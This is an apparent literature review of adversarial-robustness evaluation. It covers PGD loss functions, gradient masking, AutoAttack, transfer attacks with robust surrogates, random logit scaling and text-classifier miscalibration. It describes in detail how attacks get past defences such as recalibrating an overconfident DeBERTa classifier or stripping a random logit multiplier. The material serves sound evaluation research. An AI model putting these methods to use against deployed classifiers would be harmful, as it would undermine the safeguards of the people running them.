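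### Ordinary adversarially trained networks

The correction is much smaller for most networks. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested, 13 were between 1.2 and 3.4 points more accurate under cross-entropy PGD than under AutoAttack. The other two were neural level sets and MMA training, which is meant to increase each training image's distance from the decision boundary. When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of on the change to each pixel, the gap was between 0.1 and 1.2 points in five networks.

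The table compares several losses on five CIFAR-10 defences. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. Xu and colleagues obtained the SI-PGD figures with 20 steps from five starting points. Yu and colleagues used 100 steps, probably on the same networks, since the architectures and clean accuracies match.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
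|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 55.02 | 53.08 |
| Pre-training on extra data | 57.07 | 56.27 | 57.07 | 55.12 | 55.09 | 56.95 | 54.92 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 61.60 | 60.47 | 60.67 | 59.73 | 59.70 | 62.18 | 59.53 |
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | – | 39.77 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | – | 39.76 |

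MIFPE and T-MIFPE, which divide the logits by the gap between the top two, come close to AutoAttack. On the 13 ordinary networks, T-MIFPE was 0.05 to 0.36 points behind AutoAttack while using 100 steps instead of thousands, which makes it a good choice for quick tests during development.

SI-PGD looks much weaker in the table, partly because its runs were shorter. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, ordinary PGD with five restarts left TRADES with 56.84% accuracy, 1.6 points more than the 100-step version did. Compared with cross-entropy in the same tests, SI-PGD gained 1.8 to 2.3 points on the first three defences, and MIFPE gained 1.9 to 2.0. Using angles therefore seems to help about as much as dividing by the gap. On eight other CIFAR-10 networks trained without angles, SI-PGD was 2.2 to 4.0 points behind AutoAttack.

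Removing the dependence on logit size does not always make an attack stronger. The margin loss was weaker than cross-entropy on three of the 15 CIFAR-10 defences, and DLR was weaker on three and equal on one. Both losses concentrate on one or two wrong classes. MIFPE and T-MIFPE act on all the wrong classes, which may be why they were stronger than cross-entropy on all 15 defences.

MMA training most clearly shows a problem that none of these losses solves. T-MIFPE left 47.05% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 39.76%. On a related MMA network tested by Croce and Hein, untargeted DLR left 50.26% and DLR with nine targets left 41.74%, so the problem is probably the choice of target class. On handwritten digits, T-MIFPE left up to 3.7 points more accuracy than AutoAttack, and Square Attack was usually the strongest attack in AutoAttack's ensemble.

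### Defences that train on angles

Some defences use angles during training. Hypersphere embedding scales the features and the weights of the last layer to unit length, so the network's scores become cosines of the angles between them. It also requires the true class's score to exceed the others by a margin. Xu and colleagues' defence, SI, keeps the ordinary logits but adds a loss term based on the angles and trains on adversarial examples from SI-PGD.

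Xu and colleagues added each method to TRADES on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three losses, and under AutoAttack.

| Training | Cross-entropy PGD | Margin PGD | SI-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.23 | 52.67 | 52.24 | 50.06 |
| TRADES with hypersphere embedding | 61.45 | 52.08 | 51.57 | 49.86 |
| TRADES with SI | 58.73 | 53.56 | 54.77 | 50.60 |

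Hypersphere embedding raised accuracy by 6.2 points under the cross-entropy attack but lowered it by 0.2 under AutoAttack. Accuracy also fell slightly under the margin loss, so that attack would have been enough to expose the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that PGD is weaker here because hypersphere embedding rescales the logits. On CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy by 2.7 points under SI-PGD but lowered it by 1.1 under AutoAttack, so even an attack based on angles was misleading there.

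The SI defence has a similar but milder problem, with a gain of 3.5 points under cross-entropy PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues added SI to four training methods on two networks and two datasets. Across these 16 comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points under cross-entropy PGD and 0.2 under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 11 cases and fell in 5, with changes between −1.0 and +1.3 points. Random starting weights could cause differences of this size.

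The results were better on photographed house numbers, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points with all four methods. SI may therefore help on some datasets.

Xu and colleagues also tried RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, so logit size cannot affect it. On CIFAR-10, adding SI changed accuracy under RayS by −0.7 to +0.6 points across the four methods, which fits the AutoAttack results better than the PGD results.

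Training on angles also weakened SI-PGD, more so as the multiplier s on the cosines grew. At s = 60, SI-PGD was weaker than ordinary PGD, which left 57.4% accuracy, about 1 point less than SI-PGD did. The network had trained against SI-PGD, so it probably learned to resist that specific attack. A developer who uses an attack in training needs a different one for the final test.

### Classifiers that resist attacks by accident

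Large logit gaps can also protect a network that was not designed to resist attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. Three standard attacks failed on the three convolutional networks. Some images were still classified correctly even when the attacker could change the pixels without limit, which should always be enough to fool a classifier.

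The attacks failed at first because numerical error made the computed gradients zero. DLR could not fix this directly because it needs at least three classes and a ballot mark has only two. Mahmood and colleagues dropped its denominator, which leaves essentially the Carlini–Wagner margin, and their attacks then worked. Printing and scanning the adversarial ballots removed much of the perturbation, but some attacks still succeeded often enough to matter in a close race.

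A similar effect occurs in text classifiers. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied encoder language models that classify text. Attacks on text cannot take small gradient steps, because words are discrete. Many instead replace words one at a time and track how the predicted probability changes. If the model gives its answer a probability of almost 1 whichever word is replaced, the attacker cannot tell which replacements bring the model closer to an error.

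Raina and colleagues first produced this effect deliberately by dividing a finished model's logits by a very small temperature, then found that some training methods produce it as a side effect. One of these, DDi, normalises gradients during training, and adding gradient normalisation to other methods had the same effect. The table gives accuracy on film reviews for DeBERTa, one of the encoder models. TextFooler is an attack that replaces words.

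| Version of DeBERTa | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 17.82 | – |
| Logits enlarged on purpose | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| DDi | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| Adversarial training with gradient normalisation | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 |

The last column shows accuracy after the attacker chose a new temperature that made the model's confidence match its accuracy on a separate set of texts. The attacker searched for adversarial examples on this recalibrated copy and then tried them on the original model. For the model with enlarged logits, the apparent 37-point gain disappeared entirely.

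The same calibration did not strengthen the attack on a model with very small logits, which had 20.98% accuracy under TextFooler before calibration and 21.89% after. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack strongest lowered accuracy to 17.82%, the same as for ordinary training. That search needs many more queries, so the owner of an online service would notice it more easily.

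Training with a high temperature can also make a model more robust, even after calibration. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with the logits divided by 200, which pushes the network to produce larger logits to compensate. After calibration, accuracy under TextFooler still rose from 18.79% to 26.83%, while clean accuracy fell by 1 point. They tested only encoder classifiers, so it is unclear whether generative language models behave the same way.

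### Multiplying the logits at random

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) deliberately changes logit size to defend a model that runs as an online service, where an attacker sees only the model's output. For every query, the service multiplies all the logits by a new random number m, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The predicted class never changes, so the defence does not affect accuracy.

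The random numbers mislead attacks that search by comparing scores. Suppose the true class leads by 2 before scaling, and the attacker wants to shrink that lead. If one query draws m = 0.5, the lead appears to be 1. Later the attacker finds a better image with an unscaled lead of 1.5, but it will look better only if m is below about 0.67. When m is drawn from the range 0.5 to 1,000, that happens about once in 6,000 queries. The attacker therefore keeps the worse image and makes no progress.

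On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 13/255, Square Attack fooled the undefended network every time. Against the defence, it succeeded 59.9% of the time with the narrow range and 43.1% with the wide range. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence, repeats each query k times and averages the answers. This attack succeeded 41% to 55% of the time with k = 5 or 10, and 62% to 76% with k between 25 and 100.

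Averaging is an inefficient way to remove a random multiplier m. For the wide range, the standard deviation of m is about 58% of its mean, so the average of 100 answers still varies by about 6%. A single step of Square Attack may change the true lead by less than 6%.

DLR divides one difference of logits by another, which removes the multiplier. In the setting Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could calculate this ratio from a single query with no random error apart from rounding.

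Returning probabilities instead of logits would not prevent this, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between the scaled logits. It would slow the attack if the range is wide. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, the third class's probability becomes too small for 32-bit arithmetic once m exceeds about 34, so about one query in 29 would give a useful answer. With the narrow range, every answer would be usable.

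Dashtbani and colleagues did not test an attack that uses such ratios, so their results do not show how well the defence works against an attacker who removes the scale. Square Attack might also work less well with a ratio than with the true lead, so a test would have to measure how much of its original success rate returns. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does little against attacks that use only the predicted class, though these usually need many more queries.

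In the same paper, Dashtbani and colleagues adapt an attack to AAA, an earlier defence. AAA changes the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a wave, which traps the search in false low points. Their attack reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for ten steps. This raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took about 2,950 queries on average instead of 115.

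### How researchers test robustness now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and many papers use that accuracy as a reference. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Its results are upper bounds on true robustness, and a longer Square Attack run in Croce and Hein's paper lowered one of them by more than half.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* presents AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of defences. It gives each implementation the same computing budget and measures how close its perturbations come to the smallest ones that any attack has found. This addresses the problem that different libraries run different versions of the same attack.

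No fixed set of attacks works against every defence, so careful evaluators also design adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the particular defence. Examples include choosing a new temperature for an overconfident text classifier and reversing direction against AAA. To check whether logit size affects the result, an evaluator can repeat a cross-entropy attack with the logits multiplied by several constants. If accuracy changes a lot, the lowest figure is the most trustworthy. Testing with an unlimited budget, as in the ballot experiment, is another simple check for masked gradients.

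Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, object to relying on attacks at all. They argue that robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack, distance measure and budget, and that measuring it requires labelled test data and a lot of computation. In their tests, AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one graphics card to evaluate one large model on 1,000 images. They also note that many evaluation methods assume a classifier and are hard to apply to models that answer in text.

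Their alternative compares the edges in an image with the places where the model's input gradient is large, on the hypothesis that robust models are most sensitive along the real structure of the image. It needs one gradient per image and ranked 14 models in about 18 seconds. Across 38 models, using ordinary public images, it put pairs of models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing.

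Since PGD and AutoAttack supplied the reference rankings, this agreement cannot show that the measure would detect a weakness they miss. Logit size could also affect the measure, because for classifiers the gradient comes from the cross-entropy loss. The measure ignores the gradient's length, but if the gradient rounds to zero, as happened with neural level sets, there is no direction to compare with the image. Wang, Luo and colleagues present the measure as a fast first screening, followed by full attacks where needed.

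## What a successful transfer attack shows about a defence

Unlike AutoAttack, a transfer attack does not use the defended model's gradients or scores, so an evaluator can run one against any defence that accepts an image. If the attack fools the model, the model has a weakness at the perturbation budget used, but a model that resists the attack may still be easy to fool. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the two kinds of test on nine strongly trained ImageNet models. AutoAttack succeeded on 25% to 51% of images, while every attack that relied on transfer alone succeeded on less than 3%.

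### The nine defences that Lin and colleagues attacked

Published success rates against defended models used to be much higher. In 2019, Lin and colleagues combined SIM, which averages gradients over copies of an image with rescaled pixels, with Nesterov momentum, the Diverse Input Method and the Translation-Invariant Method. They generated adversarial examples on four undefended networks at once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on nine defended models.

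Three of these were Inception-type networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other networks to the training data. The method is meant to protect against transferred examples in particular. The combined attack fooled them 96.0%, 94.3% and 90.3% of the time, an average of 93.5%. Without SIM and Nesterov momentum, the average was 79.6%.

The other six defences mostly alter the image before classifying it. The first three in the table were the top three entries in the defence track of a 2017 NIPS competition. The figures are success rates in per cent, all with the same four surrogates.

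| Defence | What it does | MI-FGSM | Earlier best attack | Combined attack with SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level representation guided denoiser | removes the perturbation with a trained network | 36.9 | 84.8 | 96.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 29.3 | 75.3 | 91.3 |
| NIPS-r3 | third-placed competition entry | 40.8 | 80.7 | 94.4 |
| Feature distillation | applies a modified JPEG compression | 51.6 | 83.5 | 95.4 |
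| ComDefend | compresses the image with a trained network | 47.5 | 79.1 | 93.3 |
| Randomised smoothing | classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority | 27.1 | 50.3 | 71.4 |
| Mean | | 38.9 | 75.6 | 90.3 |

The networks classified almost all the clean images correctly, so subtracting an attack's success rate from 100 gives roughly the accuracy under that attack. The six defences kept about 61% accuracy under MI-FGSM, which won the attack track of the same competition, but about 10% under the combined attack. The defences were the same in both tests, so the 61% mostly reflected the weakness of MI-FGSM as a transfer attack.

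SIM accounts for only part of the 93.5%. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, adding SIM to Nesterov momentum raised the average success rate on the three ensemble-trained networks from 10.7% to 26.3%. The full combination reached 53.0% with the same surrogate, and the rest came from using four surrogates. Guo and colleagues later tested SIM with ordinary momentum on the same three networks and got results within about 1 percentage point of Lin and colleagues' figures.

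Lin and colleagues did not run white-box attacks on the nine defences, so their results don't show how robust the defences were in the first place. Similar defences have done badly in white-box tests. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence, and tests it on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, a quarter of Lin and colleagues' budget. One defence combined JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid, a final layer that distorts the output probabilities. Its accuracy was 0.59% under AutoAttack and 0.11% under the tool's attack. Another defence, which transforms the input image, had 22.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and 12.14% under the tool's attack.

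Yao and colleagues also added the JPEG and reverse-sigmoid layers to a network that had 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the layers, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 15.27%, but the tool's attack brought it back down to 5.24%. The layers made the network harder to attack with standard methods but hardly any more robust.

Randomised smoothing is different because, for each image, it can guarantee mathematically that no change up to a certain Euclidean length alters the prediction. The 71.4% success rate of transferred examples doesn't contradict this guarantee, because almost all the examples that fooled the defence must lie outside the certified region. A change of 16/255 in each of an image's 150,528 values has a length of about 24, far more than the method can certify on ImageNet.

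### Upper bounds and gradient masking

A model's robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, as Djilani and colleagues note, so evaluators run attacks to get an upper bound. One successful adversarial example shows that the model isn't robust on that image, whichever network the attacker used to compute the example. A failed example shows only that the model withstands one allowed change, and in a transfer attack the attacker computed that change to raise the loss of a different network.

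Suppose two defended models each classify 90 of 100 images correctly, and an evaluator runs a white-box attack and a transfer attack on both with the same budget.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | 90 | 90 |
| Fooled by the white-box attack | 20 | 50 |
| Fooled by the transfer attack | 45 | 5 |
| Fooled by both | 12 | 3 |
| Fooled by at least one | 53 | 52 |
| Upper bound on robust accuracy | 37% | 38% |

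The white-box attack alone would give bounds of 70% for A and 40% for B, making A look far more robust, while the transfer attack alone would reverse the ranking, with bounds of 45% and 85%. Combining the two attacks, as AutoAttack combines its four, gives nearly equal bounds, though the true values could still be lower.

Model A's results also suggest gradient masking. The white-box attack follows A's own gradient, so at the same budget it should do at least as well as an attack that follows another network's gradient. Yet only the transfer attack succeeded on 33 images, which means the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that existed. Before concluding that A masks its gradients, the evaluator should rule out simpler causes, such as too few steps or a poor step size. For Model B, the transfer attack succeeded on two images that the white-box attack missed, which is unremarkable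 because any two attacks miss different images.

When a white-box attack outperforms a transfer attack, gradient masking is still possible because both attacks may be weak. It is less likely, though, if the transfer attack is known to work well on similar models. Galloway and colleagues relied on this kind of comparison for their networks without batch normalisation, where the white-box attack was much stronger.

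The comparison also needs equal budgets. An adversarial example within 4/255 of the image is also within 16/255, so it lowers the bound at both budgets, but one that needs 16/255 doesn't affect the bound at 4/255. Djilani and colleagues describe an early study in which adversarial training with small perturbations led to gradient masking, and a transfer attack with twice the budget got around it. The larger budget would probably have helped the transfer attack even if the gradients had been sound.

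An evaluator with full access can also transfer from a modified copy of the defended model, as Yao and colleagues' tool does:

1. Remove a layer that blocks the gradient, or keep the layer but replace its gradient with that of a smoother function.
2. Compute an adversarial example on this copy.
3. Test the example on the original model and count it only if it works there.

JPEG compression needs this treatment because it rounds numbers, and a rounded value doesn't change when its input changes slightly. The simplest replacement is to compute the gradient as if the compression did nothing. This left the JPEG and reverse-sigmoid defence with 9.6% accuracy after 50 attack steps, compared with 14.9% when a small trained network supplied the gradient. A copy that differs from the target in only one layer is usually a much better surrogate than a separately trained network.

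### Recent tests on stronger models

Many papers on transfer still use the defences that Lin and colleagues attacked. In 2025, Guo and colleagues tested their multi-scale attack, the Segmented Gaussian Pyramid, on seven defences at 16/255. Six were in Lin and colleagues' test, and the seventh cleans the image with a trained network. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the pyramid's average success rate was 47.1%, compared with 32.6% for SIM. It reached 86.4% when combined with the block-shuffling attack BSR and computed on two surrogates. Guo and colleagues did not run an AutoAttack comparison, and they did not test a recent, strongly trained model. Wang and colleagues call for more work on transfer against stronger defences.

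Djilani and colleagues tested such models, taking their targets from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, and using its ImageNet budget of 4/255 and 5,000 validation images. They did not test SIM itself, but they did test Admix, which adds faint second images to SIM's pixel-scaled copies. The table shows success rates for MI-FGSM and Admix, first with an undefended WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and then with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. AutoAttack is the white-box comparison.

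| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, undefended surrogate | Admix, undefended surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | Admix, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Robust Swin-L | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Mixture of a robust and a standard network | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
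| Undefended ResNet-50 | – | 51.6 | 64.8 | 16.0 | 15.2 |

A transfer-only test with the undefended surrogate would have shown almost no drop in accuracy for any of the four defended models. With the robust surrogate, the transfer attacks succeeded on about a third as many images as AutoAttack did. Djilani and colleagues traced this improvement to the models' input gradients. Averaged over 1,000 images, a robust target's gradient was closer in direction to a robust surrogate's than to an ordinary surrogate's, even when the architectures differed.

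Admix, which combines pixel scaling with image mixing, beat MI-FGSM by 13 points on the undefended target but by less than 1 point on the defended ones. With the robust surrogate, it beat MI-FGSM only on ResNet-18. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of scaling from that of mixing, but it gives no sign that scaled copies help against strong defences.

The choice of surrogate also changes which defence looks best. The mixture was the hardest of the four defended models to fool with attacks made on the robust surrogate, but the easiest to fool with attacks made on the undefended one, probably because the mixture's standard network shares weaknesses with that surrogate.

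Allowing larger perturbations makes defended models easier to fool, but they remain far harder to fool than undefended ones. Admix examples made on an undefended surrogate fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 2.5% of the time at a perturbation limit of 4/255, 4.7% at 8/255 and 14.2% at 16/255. At 16/255, Admix fooled an undefended ResNet-50 98.3% of the time. This suggests that Lin and colleagues achieved high success rates in large part because the defences they tested were weak, although they also attacked four surrogates at once and combined more techniques.

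*Defense That Attacks* shows how much the surrogate matters at that larger budget. It used Momentum Integrated Gradients, a relative of SIM with evenly spaced scales, and averaged the gradient over 20 scaled copies. Each cell gives accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, averaged over eight target networks and four surrogates. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
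|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

An evaluator using only ordinary surrogates would have concluded that the adversarially trained targets kept about 48% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255. Changing only the surrogates lowers that to 13%, so the 35-point difference is error in the evaluation. The targets were trained with "free" adversarial training, which saves compute by reusing each gradient to update both the weights and the perturbation, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models on RobustBench.

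In this study, adversarially trained surrogates also did better against ordinary targets, whereas Djilani and colleagues found the opposite. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, got the same result as Djilani and colleagues. They ran nine attacks, at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, against 163 target models, including 83 defended models from RobustBench. Against undefended targets, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 49.2 points more than the best defended surrogate did on CIFAR-10, and by 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate lowered accuracy by more than the undefended ones did, by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

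Studies disagree about whether robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets, and the perturbation budget may explain why. Robust surrogates did better in the studies that used 16/255, including Jiang and Chen's, and worse in those that used 4/255 or 8/255, but the surrogates also differ between studies. Djilani and colleagues varied only the budget, but they used only undefended surrogates, so their test can't show whether the budget changes which kind works better. Against defended targets, robust surrogates worked better on average in every study that compared the two.

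### The case for transfer attacks as tests

Fenaux and colleagues argue that transfer attacks are the most realistic threat. Companies usually keep their models' weights secret, which prevents white-box attacks. They can also limit how often a user queries a model, which hinders attacks that search by trial and error. A transfer attack needs only one query, to submit the altered image. Fenaux and colleagues also found that most benchmarks use only undefended surrogates, which can understate the accuracy loss by a factor of up to 3.73.

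An attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence, because the best surrogate depends on it. Fenaux and colleagues modelled the choice of models as a game with two versions. In one, the defender and the attacker choose without seeing each other's choice. In the other, the defender moves first and the attacker sees whether the model is defended. Disclosure sometimes made the defender worse off. A defence can therefore look stronger in a transfer test if the attacker doesn't know about it, which is a reason to test with surrogates suited to both defended and undefended targets.

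The technical argument for testing a defence with a transfer attack is that the attack needs no gradient through the defence. Yao and colleagues had to add substitute gradients to AutoAttack before its gradient-based parts could work on defences with rounding or similar steps. Transfer attacks and attacks that use only the model's scores run on such defences unchanged. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an earlier study of adaptive black-box attacks, tested nine defences on two datasets, and on each dataset seven of them improved accuracy by less than 25%.

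*Defense That Attacks* argues that researchers should measure both how well a newly published model resists attack and how well adversarial examples made on it work against other models. Publishing a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate for other robust models. Djilani and colleagues raise the same concern and report that none of the developers of the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench had examined it.

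### The case against relying on them

The measured success rate depends on choices unrelated to the defence, such as the use of random resizing, which weakens attacks from robust surrogates. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same MI-FGSM attack in two software libraries, with the same robust surrogate and Swin-B target. It succeeded 68.6% of the time in one and 42.2% in the other, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. Running only the weaker version would have made the target look 26 points more robust.

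Jiang and Chen note that the choice of images included in the success rate can also shift it by several points. Wang and colleagues point out that a real attacker usually has to save the altered image, so its pixel values must be whole numbers between 0 and 255. Tests that keep fractional values in memory can therefore overstate the threat. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) objects to any single figure, because robustness varies with both the type of attack and the budget, and recommends testing at several budgets.

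Djilani and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from the low success rates, arguing that adversarial training can be a highly effective basic defence for models that users reach over the internet. They also argue that accuracy under AutoAttack is a useful guide to how well a model resists attackers who don't have its weights. Their data only partly support this second claim. Defences that did better against AutoAttack generally did better against the other attacks too, but this relationship disappeared among the strongest models.

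The first claim holds for the attacks and surrogates they tried. Switching to a robust surrogate raised MI-FGSM's success against Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.9% with no other change to the attack, and a method that also adjusts the weights of several surrogates through queries reached 12.6%. The models on which they ran AutoAttack are known to have adversarial examples for at least a quarter of images at that budget. A better surrogate or transfer method could find more of them.

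An evaluator who has the model is therefore better off starting with AutoAttack and using transfer attacks as a check. The check is most informative when it uses both an ordinary and a robust surrogate, on the same images and at the same perturbation budget as AutoAttack. Any image that only the transfer attacks fool lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, and a large number of them would be a reason to examine the model's gradients more closely.
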